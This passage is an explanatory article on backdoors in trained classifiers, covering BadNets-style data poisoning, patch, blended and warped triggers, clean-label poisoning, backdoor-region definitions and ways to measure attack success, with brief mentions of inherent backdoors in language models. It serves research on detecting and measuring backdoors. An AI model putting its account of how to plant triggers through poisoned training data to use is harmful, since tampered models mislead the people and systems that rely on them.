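# Backdoor regions in trained classifiers: where a trigger works, and how source-specific and source-agnostic backdoors differ

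## What is a backdoor in a trained classifier?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a machine learning model. A classifier with a backdoor handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose. A common example is a traffic-sign classifier that recognises ordinary stop signs but labels a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign. The first backdoor attacks on neural networks date from 2017. Researchers have since planted backdoors in text and speech models too, but they still usually test on images.

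### Classifiers and decision regions

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values, and the labels might be the ten digits or the names of traffic signs. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Each label has a decision region, which is the set of all inputs for which F returns that label. The regions cover the whole input space, including pixel grids that look nothing like a photograph, because F returns a label for every possible input. An image of a stop sign with a sticker on it therefore falls in some decision region, even if nobody considered stickers when building the classifier.

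Training fixes where the regions lie. The trainer collects labelled examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a total as small as it can:

Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the list of scores the network computes for example i, and the loss L measures how far those scores are from the label yᵢ. The trainer then checks the classifier's accuracy on examples held back from training. A backdoor works because the sum counts planted examples in the same way as clean ones, and because the held-back examples test the classifier only on the kinds of input they include.

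### The BadNets attack

Data poisoning means corrupting a model through its training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used it to plant backdoors in a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied a random selection of the training images and brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the originals are always dark. They gave each copy the label the attack required, so a 7 with a bright corner might be labelled 1. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the usual network on all the images.

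Such a training set contains thousands of ordinary 7s labeled 7 and a batch of 7s labeled 1. The two groups look alike except for one pixel. To lower the loss on both, the network has to make its output depend on that pixel, which is the association the attacker wanted. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks working side by side, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The user chooses the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, and a single set of weights has to do both jobs. In the digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that seemed to serve only to detect the trigger.

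Gu and colleagues tested the attack on all 90 pairs of a source digit and a different target digit, and the network never missed the attacker's label on more than 0.09% of the triggered images. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, so testing it on clean held-out data would not have revealed the backdoor. In a more realistic experiment with traffic signs, they trained three backdoored networks, each with a different trigger: a sticker the size of a Post-it note showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The networks labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

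These are old results on small networks, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still treats the patch attack as the canonical demonstration, and describes data poisoning as the most intensively studied way of inserting a backdoor. An attacker with enough access can also edit the weights of a trained model directly.

Most of the vocabulary for describing the attack was in place by 2018, when Chen, Carvalho and colleagues published *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The *target class*, t, is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here the speed limit. A *source class* is a class whose inputs the attacker wants the trigger to flip to t, here the stop sign. The *trigger function*, A, adds the trigger to a clean input x to produce A(x). A backdoor is source-specific if the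 attacker chooses one or a few source classes, and source-agnostic if every class other than t is a source class. In both cases, the attacker wants A to move images out of their correct decision regions and into the region of t.

### Kinds of trigger

For a patch, the trigger function has a simple form, which Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write as follows:

A(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

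The mask m is a grid of the same size as the image, with a 1 at each pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern p holds the colours of the patch, and ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern's pixels replace the image's pixels where the mask is 1, and the rest of the image stays the same. For the single-pixel trigger on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits, the mask has one 1 and 783 zeros.

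Other triggers replace this formula with a different rule. A blended trigger lays a faint second picture over the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon into photographs of faces by computing αk + (1 − α)x, where k is the cartoon and α is its strength. A warped trigger bends the image slightly without adding new content. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) apply the same smooth distortion to every image. An input-dependent trigger comes from a second network that generates a different pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2020) used this kind of trigger and also trained the classifier to ignore a pattern generated for another image.

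"The trigger" is an awkward term for that last kind, because the pattern changes from image to image and only the rule for making it stays the same. This is a good reason to define everything through the function A, which covers both a sticker and a generator network.

### Changed labels and clean labels

In BadNets the attacker changes labels as well as images, which is called dirty-label or corrupted-label poisoning. The wrong labels strongly push the network to rely on the trigger, but anyone who looks through the training set may find a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Some attackers also add cover images, which are correctly labeled images that contain the trigger but come from classes the attacker wants to spare.

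In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so every poisoned image appears correctly labelled. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni et al., 2019) gave an early example, with a pattern of stripes as the trigger. Such attacks also suit an attacker who cannot control the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but the labels come from antivirus signatures or another external method.

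The drawback of clean-label poisoning is that it gives a weaker training signal. According to *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), the model has to learn a clean-label backdoor without any explicit inconsistency between the poisoned inputs and their labels. A speed-limit sign with a sticker is still a speed-limit sign, so the network could classify it correctly without using the sticker. The training set also contains no example of the attacker's goal, a triggered image from another class labelled t, so the network has to generalise to that case by itself.

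### Poisoning rate and attack success rate

Papers on backdoors regularly report two percentages, and each depends on its denominator. One is the *poisoning rate*, the share of training images that the attacker has poisoned. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker who puts a trigger on 500 photographs from one class has poisoned 10% of that class and 1% of the training set, so "10%" in one paper and "1%" in another may refer to the same attack.

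Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define one ratio for the whole training set and another for each class, which is the safest practice. Readers may still be confused, because the class ratio counts images by their final label. If the 500 photographs were cats and the attacker relabelled them as aeroplanes, the aeroplane class now holds 5,500 images, and its ratio is 9.1%.

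The proportion of poisoned data can look very different depending on whether it is measured against the whole training set or only the target class. Chen, Liu and colleagues made their face-recognition attack succeed more than 90% of the time with about 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000, which is less than 0.01% of the data. The training set covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, and all the poisoned images were labeled as one person. If that person had an average number of pictures, the poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of everything the network saw under that name. The small count still matters to anyone guarding the data, since a single insider could slip in 50 images, but it is less clear that the network learned the backdoor from very little evidence.

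The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, counted over the inputs whose label the attacker wants to change. Authors agree on counting inputs that receive the target label, but differ on which test inputs to include. Guo and colleagues leave out test images of the target class, and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) also excludes target-class inputs. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues includes the whole test set. If the target class is "aeroplane", that formula counts an aeroplane image still classified as an aeroplane after the trigger is added as a success, even though the trigger did not change its label.

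A backdoor's measured success rate depends on which test images are counted. Suppose a test set has ten equal classes, and a trigger flips every image of one source class to the target label but no image of the other eight, while images of the target class keep their label. The success rate is 100% over the source class, 11% over all classes except the target, and 20% over the whole test set. A trigger that does nothing would still have a 10% success rate over the whole set, or 50% if the classifier had only two labels, because images of the target class count as successes. The rate also depends on the threshold for success. Chen, Liu and colleagues counted a triggered face as a success only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

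### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An attacker can fool a classifier without tampering with its training by using an adversarial example, an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker studies the model or queries it many times to find a small change Δ such that F(x + Δ) differs from F(x), typically starting a new search for each input. Gu and colleagues call such inputs "bugs in non-malicious models". In 2025, NIST still described designing models that resist them without losing accuracy as an open problem.

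With adversarial examples, the attacker has to find an input change that works on an existing model. A backdoor attacker instead starts by picking a convenient trigger, such as a yellow sticker or a pair of glasses, and training then makes the model respond to it. The attacker therefore needs some way to interfere with the data, the training process or the finished weights.

A universal adversarial patch is an intermediate case. It is a single pattern that fools an honestly trained model on many different inputs, and Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe it as a kind of "ghost" backdoor. The attacker cannot choose what the patch looks like, since its design depends on the model, and it usually succeeds less often than a real trigger. Because such patches exist, a misclassified patched image does not prove that anyone planted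 a backdoor. Even an ordinary sticker can cause errors, so some of the errors that a trigger produces would have happened without a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiment, the average accuracy of the honestly trained network fell from 90% to 82% when Gu and colleagues put the yellow square on the signs, presumably because a sticker makes any sign harder to read.

A high success rate also doesn't fully show which inputs the trigger works on. For the attack on stop signs, Gu and colleagues report how often the sticker made the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit. They give no figure for a warning sign with the same sticker, although the network must put that image in some decision region too. The network may have learned that a sticker means "speed limit", or only that a sticker on a stop sign does, and the published success rate is consistent with both. The trigger also failed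 on between 6% and 10% of the stop signs that carried it.

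## Which inputs make up a backdoor region?

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the *backdoor region*, B, as the set of inputs on which a trigger works. An input belongs to B only if the backdoored model, F_bd, gives its triggered version the target label and the *benign counterpart*, F_cl, would not. F_cl is the model that the same clean data would have produced without the backdoor. The definition includes F_cl to close a loophole in the one that earlier papers had used.

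### The loophole in the older definition

Under the older definition, a backdoor consists of a trigger function A and a target label t such that

F_bd(A(x)) = t ≠ F_cl(x)

The formula requires that the triggered image get the label t and that the clean image get some other label. This fits the attack on stop signs, but the formula puts no limit on A, so every working classifier has a backdoor by this definition. For example, A could ignore its input and always return a photograph of a speed-limit sign. Any competent classifier labels that photograph "speed limit" and gives the original stop sign a different label, so the condition holds. It holds for every image outside the target class, even when F_bd is a clean model.

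Tang and colleagues repair the definition with one more condition:

F_bd(A(x)) = t, where F_cl(x) ≠ t and F_cl(A(x)) ≠ t

The benign counterpart must now assign the original label to the triggered image as well as the clean one. The trivial trigger fails this condition because the benign counterpart labels the substituted photograph "speed limit", but the BadNets trigger usually meets it because a stop sign with a Post-it note is usually still labeled "stop". The condition also excludes mistakes that a sticker causes without any backdoor, such as when the benign counterpart labels a particular stickered stop sign "speed limit".

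### The definition and its two formulas

A trigger may work on only part of the input space, so the full definition of a backdoor region B has two conditions. For every x in B, F_bd(A(x)) = t, while F_cl assigns t to neither x nor A(x). For every x outside B, F_bd(A(x)) = F_cl(A(x)), so the trigger has the same effect as it would on a benign model, which may be no effect.

Tang and colleagues then write out the region for the two main kinds of backdoor. In set notation, the source-agnostic region is

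B = {x : F_cl(x) ≠ t and F_cl(A(x)) ≠ t}

This takes the whole input space and removes the inputs that the benign counterpart already assigns to the target class, along with those that it assigns there once they carry the trigger. For a source-specific backdoor with source class s, the region is

B = {x : F_cl(x) = s and F_cl(A(x)) ≠ t}

Neither formula includes F_bd, so both describe the region of a backdoor that works perfectly. The backdoor in a trained network may fall well short of that.

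B contains clean images. The *triggered set*, A(B), contains the same images after the trigger function has changed them. In the traffic-sign attack, B contains pictures of bare stop signs, and A(B) contains those pictures with stickers added to the signs. The phrase "the inputs on which the backdoor fires" could mean either set. The two models disagree on A(B) but should agree on B, so a tester could run every image in B through the classifier without noticing the backdoor. A(B) can also be smaller than B, because a patch hides what is beneath it, and photographs that differ only there become identical once the patch is applied.

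Tang and colleagues define B over all possible inputs, including images that already carry the patch. Adding the same patch again doesn't change such an image, so under this definition a stop sign with the sticker can belong to both B and A(B). Restricting B to clean inputs prevents this overlap.

Each region also belongs to one exact trigger function A. Moving the sticker two centimetres to the left strictly gives a different A with its own region, although the same network may well respond to both. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on backdoor detection, takes a looser view. It calls inputs "robust inputs" if slight variations of the trigger still work on them, and treats a backdoor with more of them as having a larger region.

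### A worked example

For example, suppose a test set has ten classes with 100 images each. The target is class 0, and in the source-specific case the source is class 3. The benign counterpart labels all 1,000 clean images correctly. When the images carry the trigger, it misclassifies five images from other classes as class 0, including one from class 3.

For the source-agnostic backdoor, the 100 images of class 0 are excluded because they already have the target label. The five images that the benign counterpart misclassifies are also excluded, leaving 895. For the source-specific backdoor, only the 100 images of class 3 are candidates, and one is excluded, leaving 99. The older definition would have given 900 and 100 images.

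The second line of the definition requires the backdoored model to give the same outputs as the benign counterpart outside B, including the mistakes. Four of the five mistaken images come from classes other than 3, so even a perfect source-specific backdoor sends four of the 800 triggered images in those classes to class 0. The sticker causes the same four errors in the benign counterpart, but someone who measured only the backdoored model's 0.5% rate might wrongly conclude that the backdoor works outside its source class.

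### Pairings of source and target

The backdoors described so far have one target label. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines a wider family, called X2X, in which the attacker chooses a set of pairs (s, t), each made up of a source class s and its target class t. A class cannot be its own target, and no class can be the source in two different pairs, because a single trigger cannot make the classifier give the same image two labels. The familiar kinds of backdoor are special cases, shown here for a classifier of the ten digits.

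| Kind | Source classes | Example | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One | 7 becomes 1 | 1 |
| Several-to-one | A chosen group | 4, 7 and 9 become 1 | 2 to 8 |
| All-to-one | Every class except the target | Every other digit becomes 1 | 9 |
| All-to-all | Every class | Each digit becomes the next one up, and 9 becomes 0 | 10 |
| Arbitrary pairings (X2X) | Any number | 7 becomes 1, 4 becomes 1, 3 becomes 8 | 1 to 10 |

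Xiang and colleagues call several-to-one backdoors "X-to-one", and note that others call them partial backdoors. One-to-one and several-to-one backdoors are source-specific, while all-to-one backdoors are source-agnostic. All-to-all backdoors are neither clearly source-specific nor clearly source-agnostic, since the trigger works on every class but the result depends on which class the image came from.

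The formula for the source-specific region extends to backdoors with several source-target pairs (s, t). The region is then the union, over all pairs, of the inputs that F_cl assigns to s and whose triggered versions it does not assign to t. With several pairs, a target class is no longer automatically excluded. In an all-to-all attack on the 1,000 images, class 0 is both a source and a target, so the region could contain every test image.

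With a single trigger, an attacker can leave each of the ten digits' labels unchanged or switch it to any of the nine others, which gives 10¹⁰ (ten billion) arrangements, including the one that changes nothing. An attacker can also plant several triggers, each with its own target label, but Xiang and colleagues treat that case separately because it amounts to several all-to-one attacks on the same network.

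Papers use different terms for source-specific and source-agnostic backdoors. Gao and colleagues call them "class-specific" and "class-agnostic", and noted in 2020 that most attacks and countermeasures were class-agnostic. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls them "label-specific" and "universal". The terms are interchangeable as long as one checks whether an author is describing the attacker's plan or the finished model.

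### Which benign counterpart?

The definition refers to a single benign counterpart, F_cl, but the same clean data can produce many slightly different models because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Tang and colleagues trained 200 benign models on handwritten digits, any of which could equally serve as F_cl. The models' accuracy averaged 99.25%, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points. Two models with different accuracies must disagree on some images, and two with the same accuracy may still make different mistakes.

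The choice of F_cl makes no difference for most images, because every reasonable model would label them alike. Only borderline images move in and out of B. An experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests how many there can be. They trained three clean models, each on a random 80% of the same training data, and searched each one for a small patch that would flip images of one chosen class to another. The patch they found on the third model flipped 93.1% of the images on that model, but only 81.6% on the first and 80.9% on the second. If an attacker used this patch as a trigger, at most 6.9% of the source class could belong to the backdoor region with the third model as F_cl, and at most 18.4% with the first. This is an extreme case, because they designed the patch to fool a clean model and trained the three models on somewhat different data. An ordinary yellow square would probably leave a much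 smaller gap.

One way out is to use the true label as the reference. Tang and colleagues do this when they introduce their notation, where they describe the benign model as one that outputs the ground truth, although in their experiments they have to use trained models. An earlier definition, in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), has no benign model at all. That paper uses backdoors as watermarks, so that the owner of a network can later prove where it came from. A backdoor there is a set of inputs, the "trigger set", together with labels that differ from the true ones. (These are the inputs that produce the wrong labels, so the trigger set corresponds to A(B) and not to B.)

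The true label is unique, and it also deals with the trivial trigger, because a photograph of a speed-limit sign does show a speed-limit sign. But using it means that every mistake on a triggered image counts towards the backdoor. In the worked example, the five images that the benign model misclassifies would return to the regions, which would again have 900 and 100 members. This is a real distortion, since a sticker alone can lower a clean network's accuracy by several points, as it did in the BadNets experiment. It seems better to keep the benign model and say which one was used, or to train several and admit an image to B only if none of them gives its triggered version the target label.

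### Agreement outside the region

The second line of the definition requires the two models to give the same label to every triggered image whose clean version lies outside B. Chen and colleagues' 2018 definition had already required the poisoned and clean networks to agree on every image without the trigger.

Real networks meet neither requirement. In BadNets, the error rate on clean digits rose by up to 0.17 percentage points. With a rise of that size, the backdoored and benign networks label at least 17 in every 10,000 clean images differently. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls trigger-free inputs on which the two models differ "side-effect inputs". Gao and colleagues require only that the backdoored model show no perceivable loss of performance on clean inputs.

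Triggered images can violate the definition in two ways. First, the backdoored network might classify a blurred stop sign with a sticker as "yield" where the benign one classifies it as "stop". This output is neither the target label nor the benign label, so the sign satisfies neither line of the definition. Second, the two models can disagree on images of the target class itself. Suppose the sticker makes the benign model misclassify a speed-limit sign as a warning sign. A backdoored network that has learned to associate the sticker with "speed limit" will probably classify this sign correctly. The sign cannot belong to B, because F_cl gave its clean version the target label, but the definition requires the two models to agree outside B. The more strongly a network has learned a source-agnostic backdoor, the more often this second case will occur.

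Read literally, the definition gives almost no real network a backdoor region, because no choice of B satisfies both lines for every input. It is more sensible to use the first line to decide which inputs belong to B and to treat the second as a goal that models meet to varying degrees. B then exists for every pair of models, and anyone interested in the disagreements outside B can count them separately.

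### Intended and realised regions

More seriously, Tang and colleagues use B for two different things. In their definition of the region, B depends on what the backdoored model does. A page later, they define the backdoor task as the one "the adversary intends to accomplish", and B is part of that definition. Their training algorithm also takes B as an input, before any backdoored model exists. The two formulas for B follow this second use, so they don't include F_bd.

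The *intended region* is the set of inputs the attacker wants to flip, and the *realised region* is the set that the trained model actually flips. Most formal definitions start from the attacker's side. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives the attacker "a set S' of inputs of interest" before any poisoning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) includes a "backdoor set" in its definition of a backdoor, along with one algorithm that trains the model and another that alters an input to activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) starts from the trained model, but places the region among the network's internal features instead of its inputs.

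The intended and realised regions can differ greatly. Tang and colleagues planted one-to-one backdoors in classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, with class 1 as the source and class 0 as the target. The BadNets patch succeeded 99.97% of the time when they poisoned 500 images, but only 38.85% of the time when they poisoned about 25. The patch and the attacker's intent were the same in both cases, so the source-specific formula gives the same region for both networks. However, the second network's realised region covers less than 40% of the images the attacker intended to affect.

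A realised region can also include inputs outside the intended region. In the 1,000-image example, suppose a trained network flips 90 of the 99 class-3 images in the intended region. It also flips 40 triggered images from other classes that the benign counterpart would not have sent to class 0. The realised region then has 130 members, which makes it larger than the intended region, but it misses nine of the images that the attacker wanted.

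Xiang and colleagues' method for finding backdoors works in practice on attacks with a single source-target pair, although it compares different pairs and so would be expected to need at least two. In a footnote, they attribute this to this kind of spillover, which earlier research called "collateral damage", where a trigger meant for one class also changes how the model classifies images from others.

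The same ambiguity affects the terms "source-specific" and "source-agnostic". *BadPatches* (te Lintelo, Chan and Picek, 2025) sorts attacks by which training images the attacker poisons. An attack is source-specific if those images come from one defined class and source-agnostic if they may come from any class. Gao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the trigger's effect depends on the class of the input. An attacker who poisons only images of stop signs could end up with a network that labels any image containing a sticker as "speed limit". This attack would be source-specific under the first scheme and class-agnostic under the second.

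Even a careful test can measure one region in place of the other. To decide in practice whether an image belongs to B, for a backdoor from class 1 to class 0, Tang and colleagues check that both models assign the clean image to class 1. They do not apply the trigger. This is a reasonable test for the intended region, and it is also nearly right for the realised region of the network with a success rate of 99.97%. For the network that flips 38.85% of its source class, it would count more than twice as many images as the trigger affects.

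### Inherent backdoors

Universal adversarial patches are one kind of trigger that works on models nobody has attacked. Tao and colleagues searched 40 image classifiers and 14 language models, which others had trained on clean data and released, for the kinds of triggers that attackers plant. They found 315, with at least one in every model. With a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, the standard image classifier VGG16 gave 93.82% of 50,000 test photographs the same label. A language model that judges whether film reviews are favourable got 90% of them wrong when the word "tomatoes" was added. Tao and colleagues call these *inherent backdoors*, and others call them natural or intrinsic backdoors.

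Under Tang and colleagues' definition, the backdoor region B of a clean model is empty, however well a patch works on it. If nobody has tampered with the model, F_bd and F_cl are the same model, so an input could belong to B only if that model both gave the triggered image the label t and did not.

Tao and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers both planted and inherent backdoors. The model must be accurate on clean inputs. The same transformation must send most of the clean inputs concerned to the intended label, which rules out adversarial examples computed separately for each image. A person who looks at the triggered image must also still put it in its original class. This last condition serves the same purpose as the benign counterpart does for Tang and colleagues. A trigger that swaps a stop sign for a speed-limit sign fails this condition, because anyone can see that the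 sign has changed.

A search algorithm cannot include a human observer, so Tao and colleagues instead limit how much the trigger may change the image. For each kind of trigger, they set the limit at the size of the change the planted version makes. This allows some odd cases. The planted composite backdoor, for example, covers half of the picture with part of another image, so the search for its inherent version may also replace half the picture. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, such triggers succeeded 99.95% of the time on average. Tao and colleagues find this unsurprising, and such a trigger is close to the trivial one that started this discussion. The test with a benign counterpart would exclude nearly all of these images.

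The right definition depends on the question. An investigator checking whether a supplier tampered with a network needs the comparison with a benign model. Someone who runs a traffic-sign classifier has reason to worry about any sticker that causes a misclassification, regardless of who or what created the vulnerability.

The choice hardly affects the size of the region when the trigger has little effect on clean models. Image warping seems to come closest to this. When Tao and colleagues searched the same 20 models for warps that would act as triggers, the best they found succeeded only 31.5% of the time on average, and an attacker's arbitrary warp should do worse. The choice matters far more for a patch like the one for VGG16. Suppose an attacker poisoned that network with the same patch and raised the patch's success rate to 100%. With the original network as the benign counterpart, the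 backdoor region could contain at most 3,090 of the 50,000 photographs, because the patch already worked on the other 46,910.

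## How is the extent of a backdoor region measured?

The most direct way to measure a backdoor region is to add the trigger to every image in a test set and count the images that receive the target label. The attack success rate estimates how much of the intended region the trained model covers. The *off-source rate* is the share of triggered images from neither the source classes nor the target class that receive the target label, and it estimates how far the backdoor extends beyond the intended region. Researchers have also tried to measure a region's probability and volume, which is much harder.

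### Counting flipped images

In the earlier example of 1,000 test images, with class 3 as the source and class 0 as the target, the intended region has 99 images. The 796 images from the other eight classes could show spillover. Suppose a backdoored network flips 97 of the 99 and 40 of the 796. Its attack success rate is 98.0% and its off-source rate is 5.0%. The realised region has 137 images, and 29% of them come from classes the attacker wanted to spare. A low off-source rate can still add up to many images because the other eight classes together have about eight times as many images as the source class.

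A tester without a benign counterpart to the backdoored network cannot exclude the five images, one of them from class 3, that the trigger alone misdirects. If the backdoored network sends them to class 0 as well, the tester counts 98 flips among the 100 source images and 44 among the other 800. The success rate is still 98.0%, but the off-source rate rises to 5.5%.

The baseline is the rate at which triggered images receive the target label when there is no backdoor. One way to measure it is to run the whole experiment without poisoning any images. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 experiments, some without poisoned images. In the unpoisoned runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, triggered images received the target label at most 0.8% of the time on average, whichever defence the researchers applied.

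Published off-source rates are often well above such a baseline. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) reported a source-specific backdoor that flipped 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tested networks that classify recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking whole pictures. With three source classes out of ten, its three triggers had success rates of 79% to 84% and off-source rates of 27% to 41%. The trigger with the highest off-source rate flipped 79.00% of images from the source classes and 41.33% of the others. Six classes are neither source nor target, so if the classes are of equal size, slightly more than half of the images this trigger flips come from classes the attacker wanted to leave unaffected.

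### Rates by class

A single off-source rate is an average over several classes, so very different backdoors can have the same rate. For example, two networks, P and Q, could each flip 97 of the 99 source images and 40 of the 796 others. The 796 exclude four images that the trigger alone misdirects, one each from classes 5, 6, 8 and 9, which leaves 99 images in each of those classes.

| Class | Images counted | Flipped by P | Flipped by Q |
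|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (source) | 99 | 97 (98.0%) | 97 (98.0%) |
| 8 | 99 | 5 (5.1%) | 33 (33.3%) |
| 5, 6 and 9, each | 99 | 5 (5.1%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| 1, 2, 4 and 7, each | 100 | 5 (5.0%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| All except 0 and 3 | 796 | 40 (5.0%) | 40 (5.0%) |

P has a little spillover in every class. Q has almost none except in class 8, where the trigger works on a third of the images. Someone who relies on the classifier to recognise class 8 would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the two averages.

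Real classifiers can behave like Q. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) reports a "class collateral damage rate", measured by adding the trigger to 1,000 clean test images from each class that the attacker had not chosen. In many of the classifiers, the trigger sent a significant share of some of these classes to the target label. The paper attributes this to patterns that some classes share with the source class. A digit classifier that has learned to flip 7s might therefore flip some 1s too. The paper also notes that this spillover is hard to distinguish from a backdoor with several source classes. Similarly, Q's table alone doesn't show whether the attacker intended the trigger to work on class 8, where it flips only some images.

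These rates have no standard names. *Mudjacking* (2024) uses "ASR-source" and "ASR-other", where ASR stands for attack success rate, and *T-Backdoor* uses "false trigger rate". *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which uses real objects as triggers, calls the off-source rate the "suspicion rate". It also reports a "false positive rate", which is the share of source-class images that flip when they contain an object that only resembles the trigger. The false positive rate measures how exact the trigger has to be, and a backdoor could be low on one of these two rates and high on the other.

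### The denominator

How an author treats images of the target class also affects the attack success rate. Suppose a source-agnostic backdoor flips exactly half of the 900 test images outside the target class, and the 100 target-class images keep their label. Three published methods would give three different success rates:

- *Partial train and isolate, mitigate backdoor attack* (2024) removes the target class before testing. The rate is 450 out of 900, or 50%.
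- *DeBackdoor* (2025) keeps it, so that the denominator is the same for every class. The rate is 550 out of 1,000, or 55%.
- *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) counts only images that newly receive the target label, but divides by the size of the whole test set. The rate is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, and even a perfect backdoor could not exceed 90%.

With K classes of equal size, including the target class raises a true rate r to r + (1 − r)/K. For ten classes, a rate of 98% becomes 98.2%, but a rate of 5% becomes 14.5%. The inflation is therefore largest when the trigger rarely works, such as in a model that someone has tried to repair. It shrinks as the number of classes grows, and with 100 classes a rate of 5% becomes just under 6%.

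### Sampling error and repeated training

Each measured rate has some uncertainty because the test set is a sample. If the true rate is p and the test uses n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 970 flips in 1,000 images, the standard error is about 0.54 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the measured rate is 97% plus or minus about 1 point.

Rates by class are less certain because each rests on fewer images. For 97 flips out of 99, the simple margin would extend past 100%, but a Wilson interval, which behaves better near the extremes, runs from about 93% to 99%. One flip in 100 images is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the difference between P and Q in class 7, five flips against one, could easily be chance. The difference in class 8 is unlikely to be chance, since 33 flips out of 99 has a margin of only about 9 points. The uncertainty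 in small samples is a good reason to test 1,000 images per class where the data allow it.

These margins describe a single trained network. A second network, trained on the same poisoned data or attacked with a different pair of classes, may have quite a different region. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested ten random pairs of source and target classes from the photograph collection ImageNet. The average success rate on the source class was 69.3%, with a spread of 14.8 points. If the spread is a standard deviation, as seems likely, rates of 55% for one pair and 84% for another would not be unusual. Testing only one pair could therefore give a misleading estimate of how well the attack works, even with many images.

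Abad and colleagues found similar instability when they repeated a BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed from run to run for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. So they recommend repeating experiments and reporting the spread as well as the average.

Their other recommendations include publishing code, testing several kinds of attack and reporting what a defence does to a model without a backdoor. None of the eleven is to report success rates by class or an off-source rate. This is a serious omission for source-specific attacks, because a tester who follows every recommendation could still give P and Q the same score. According to the review, only about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and about 80% of those at security conferences report even the overall success rate.

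### The probability of the region

Each of these rates describes part of the region. Tang and colleagues also use a single number for the whole of it, Pr(B), which is the probability that an ordinary input falls in B. It follows from the rates by class, as long as one knows how common each class is:

Pr(B) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

Here w is a class's share of ordinary inputs, and r is the share of that class that belongs to B. In the 1,000-image test set every w is 0.1, so Pr(B) is 13.7% for both P and Q. With ten equal classes, Pr(B) is at most 10% for a perfect source-specific backdoor with one source class and at most 90% for a perfect source-agnostic backdoor.

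Test sets often have classes of equal size, but the inputs a classifier receives in use are seldom so balanced. Suppose 2% of the pictures from a car's camera show stop signs, the source class, and 10% show the target class. If the trigger works on 98% of stop signs and 5% of everything else outside the target class, Pr(B) is 6.4%. More than two-thirds of that comes from pictures outside the source class. In practice, a source-specific backdoor can therefore work mostly on inputs outside its source class, even with a high success rate and a low off-source rate.

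### The ratio κ

Tang and colleagues also compare the backdoor region with the triggered set. Pr(A(B)) is the probability that an ordinary input happens to be one of the triggered images already, without any attacker. For the yellow sticker, this would be how often a camera comes across a stop sign that has exactly that sticker in exactly that place. They define

κ = Pr(B) / Pr(A(B))

A large κ (kappa) means the triggered images are much rarer than the clean ones they came from. Tang and colleagues need κ to calculate the "backdoor distance", their measure of how much a backdoored model's task differs from a benign one's.

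They estimated κ for the six attacks in their one-to-one experiments on CIFAR-10. They also give each trigger's norm, the average distance between a clean image and its triggered version. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with the values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last column below converts the logarithms they report back into ratios.

| Attack | Trigger | Norm | ln κ | κ |
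|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSA (their own) | Small change made by a trained network | 3.13 | 3.07 | about 22 |
| Wasserstein | Change that leaves the network's internal features looking normal | 2.86 | 4.01 | about 55 |
| BadNets | Patch | 2.37 | 5.98 | about 400 |
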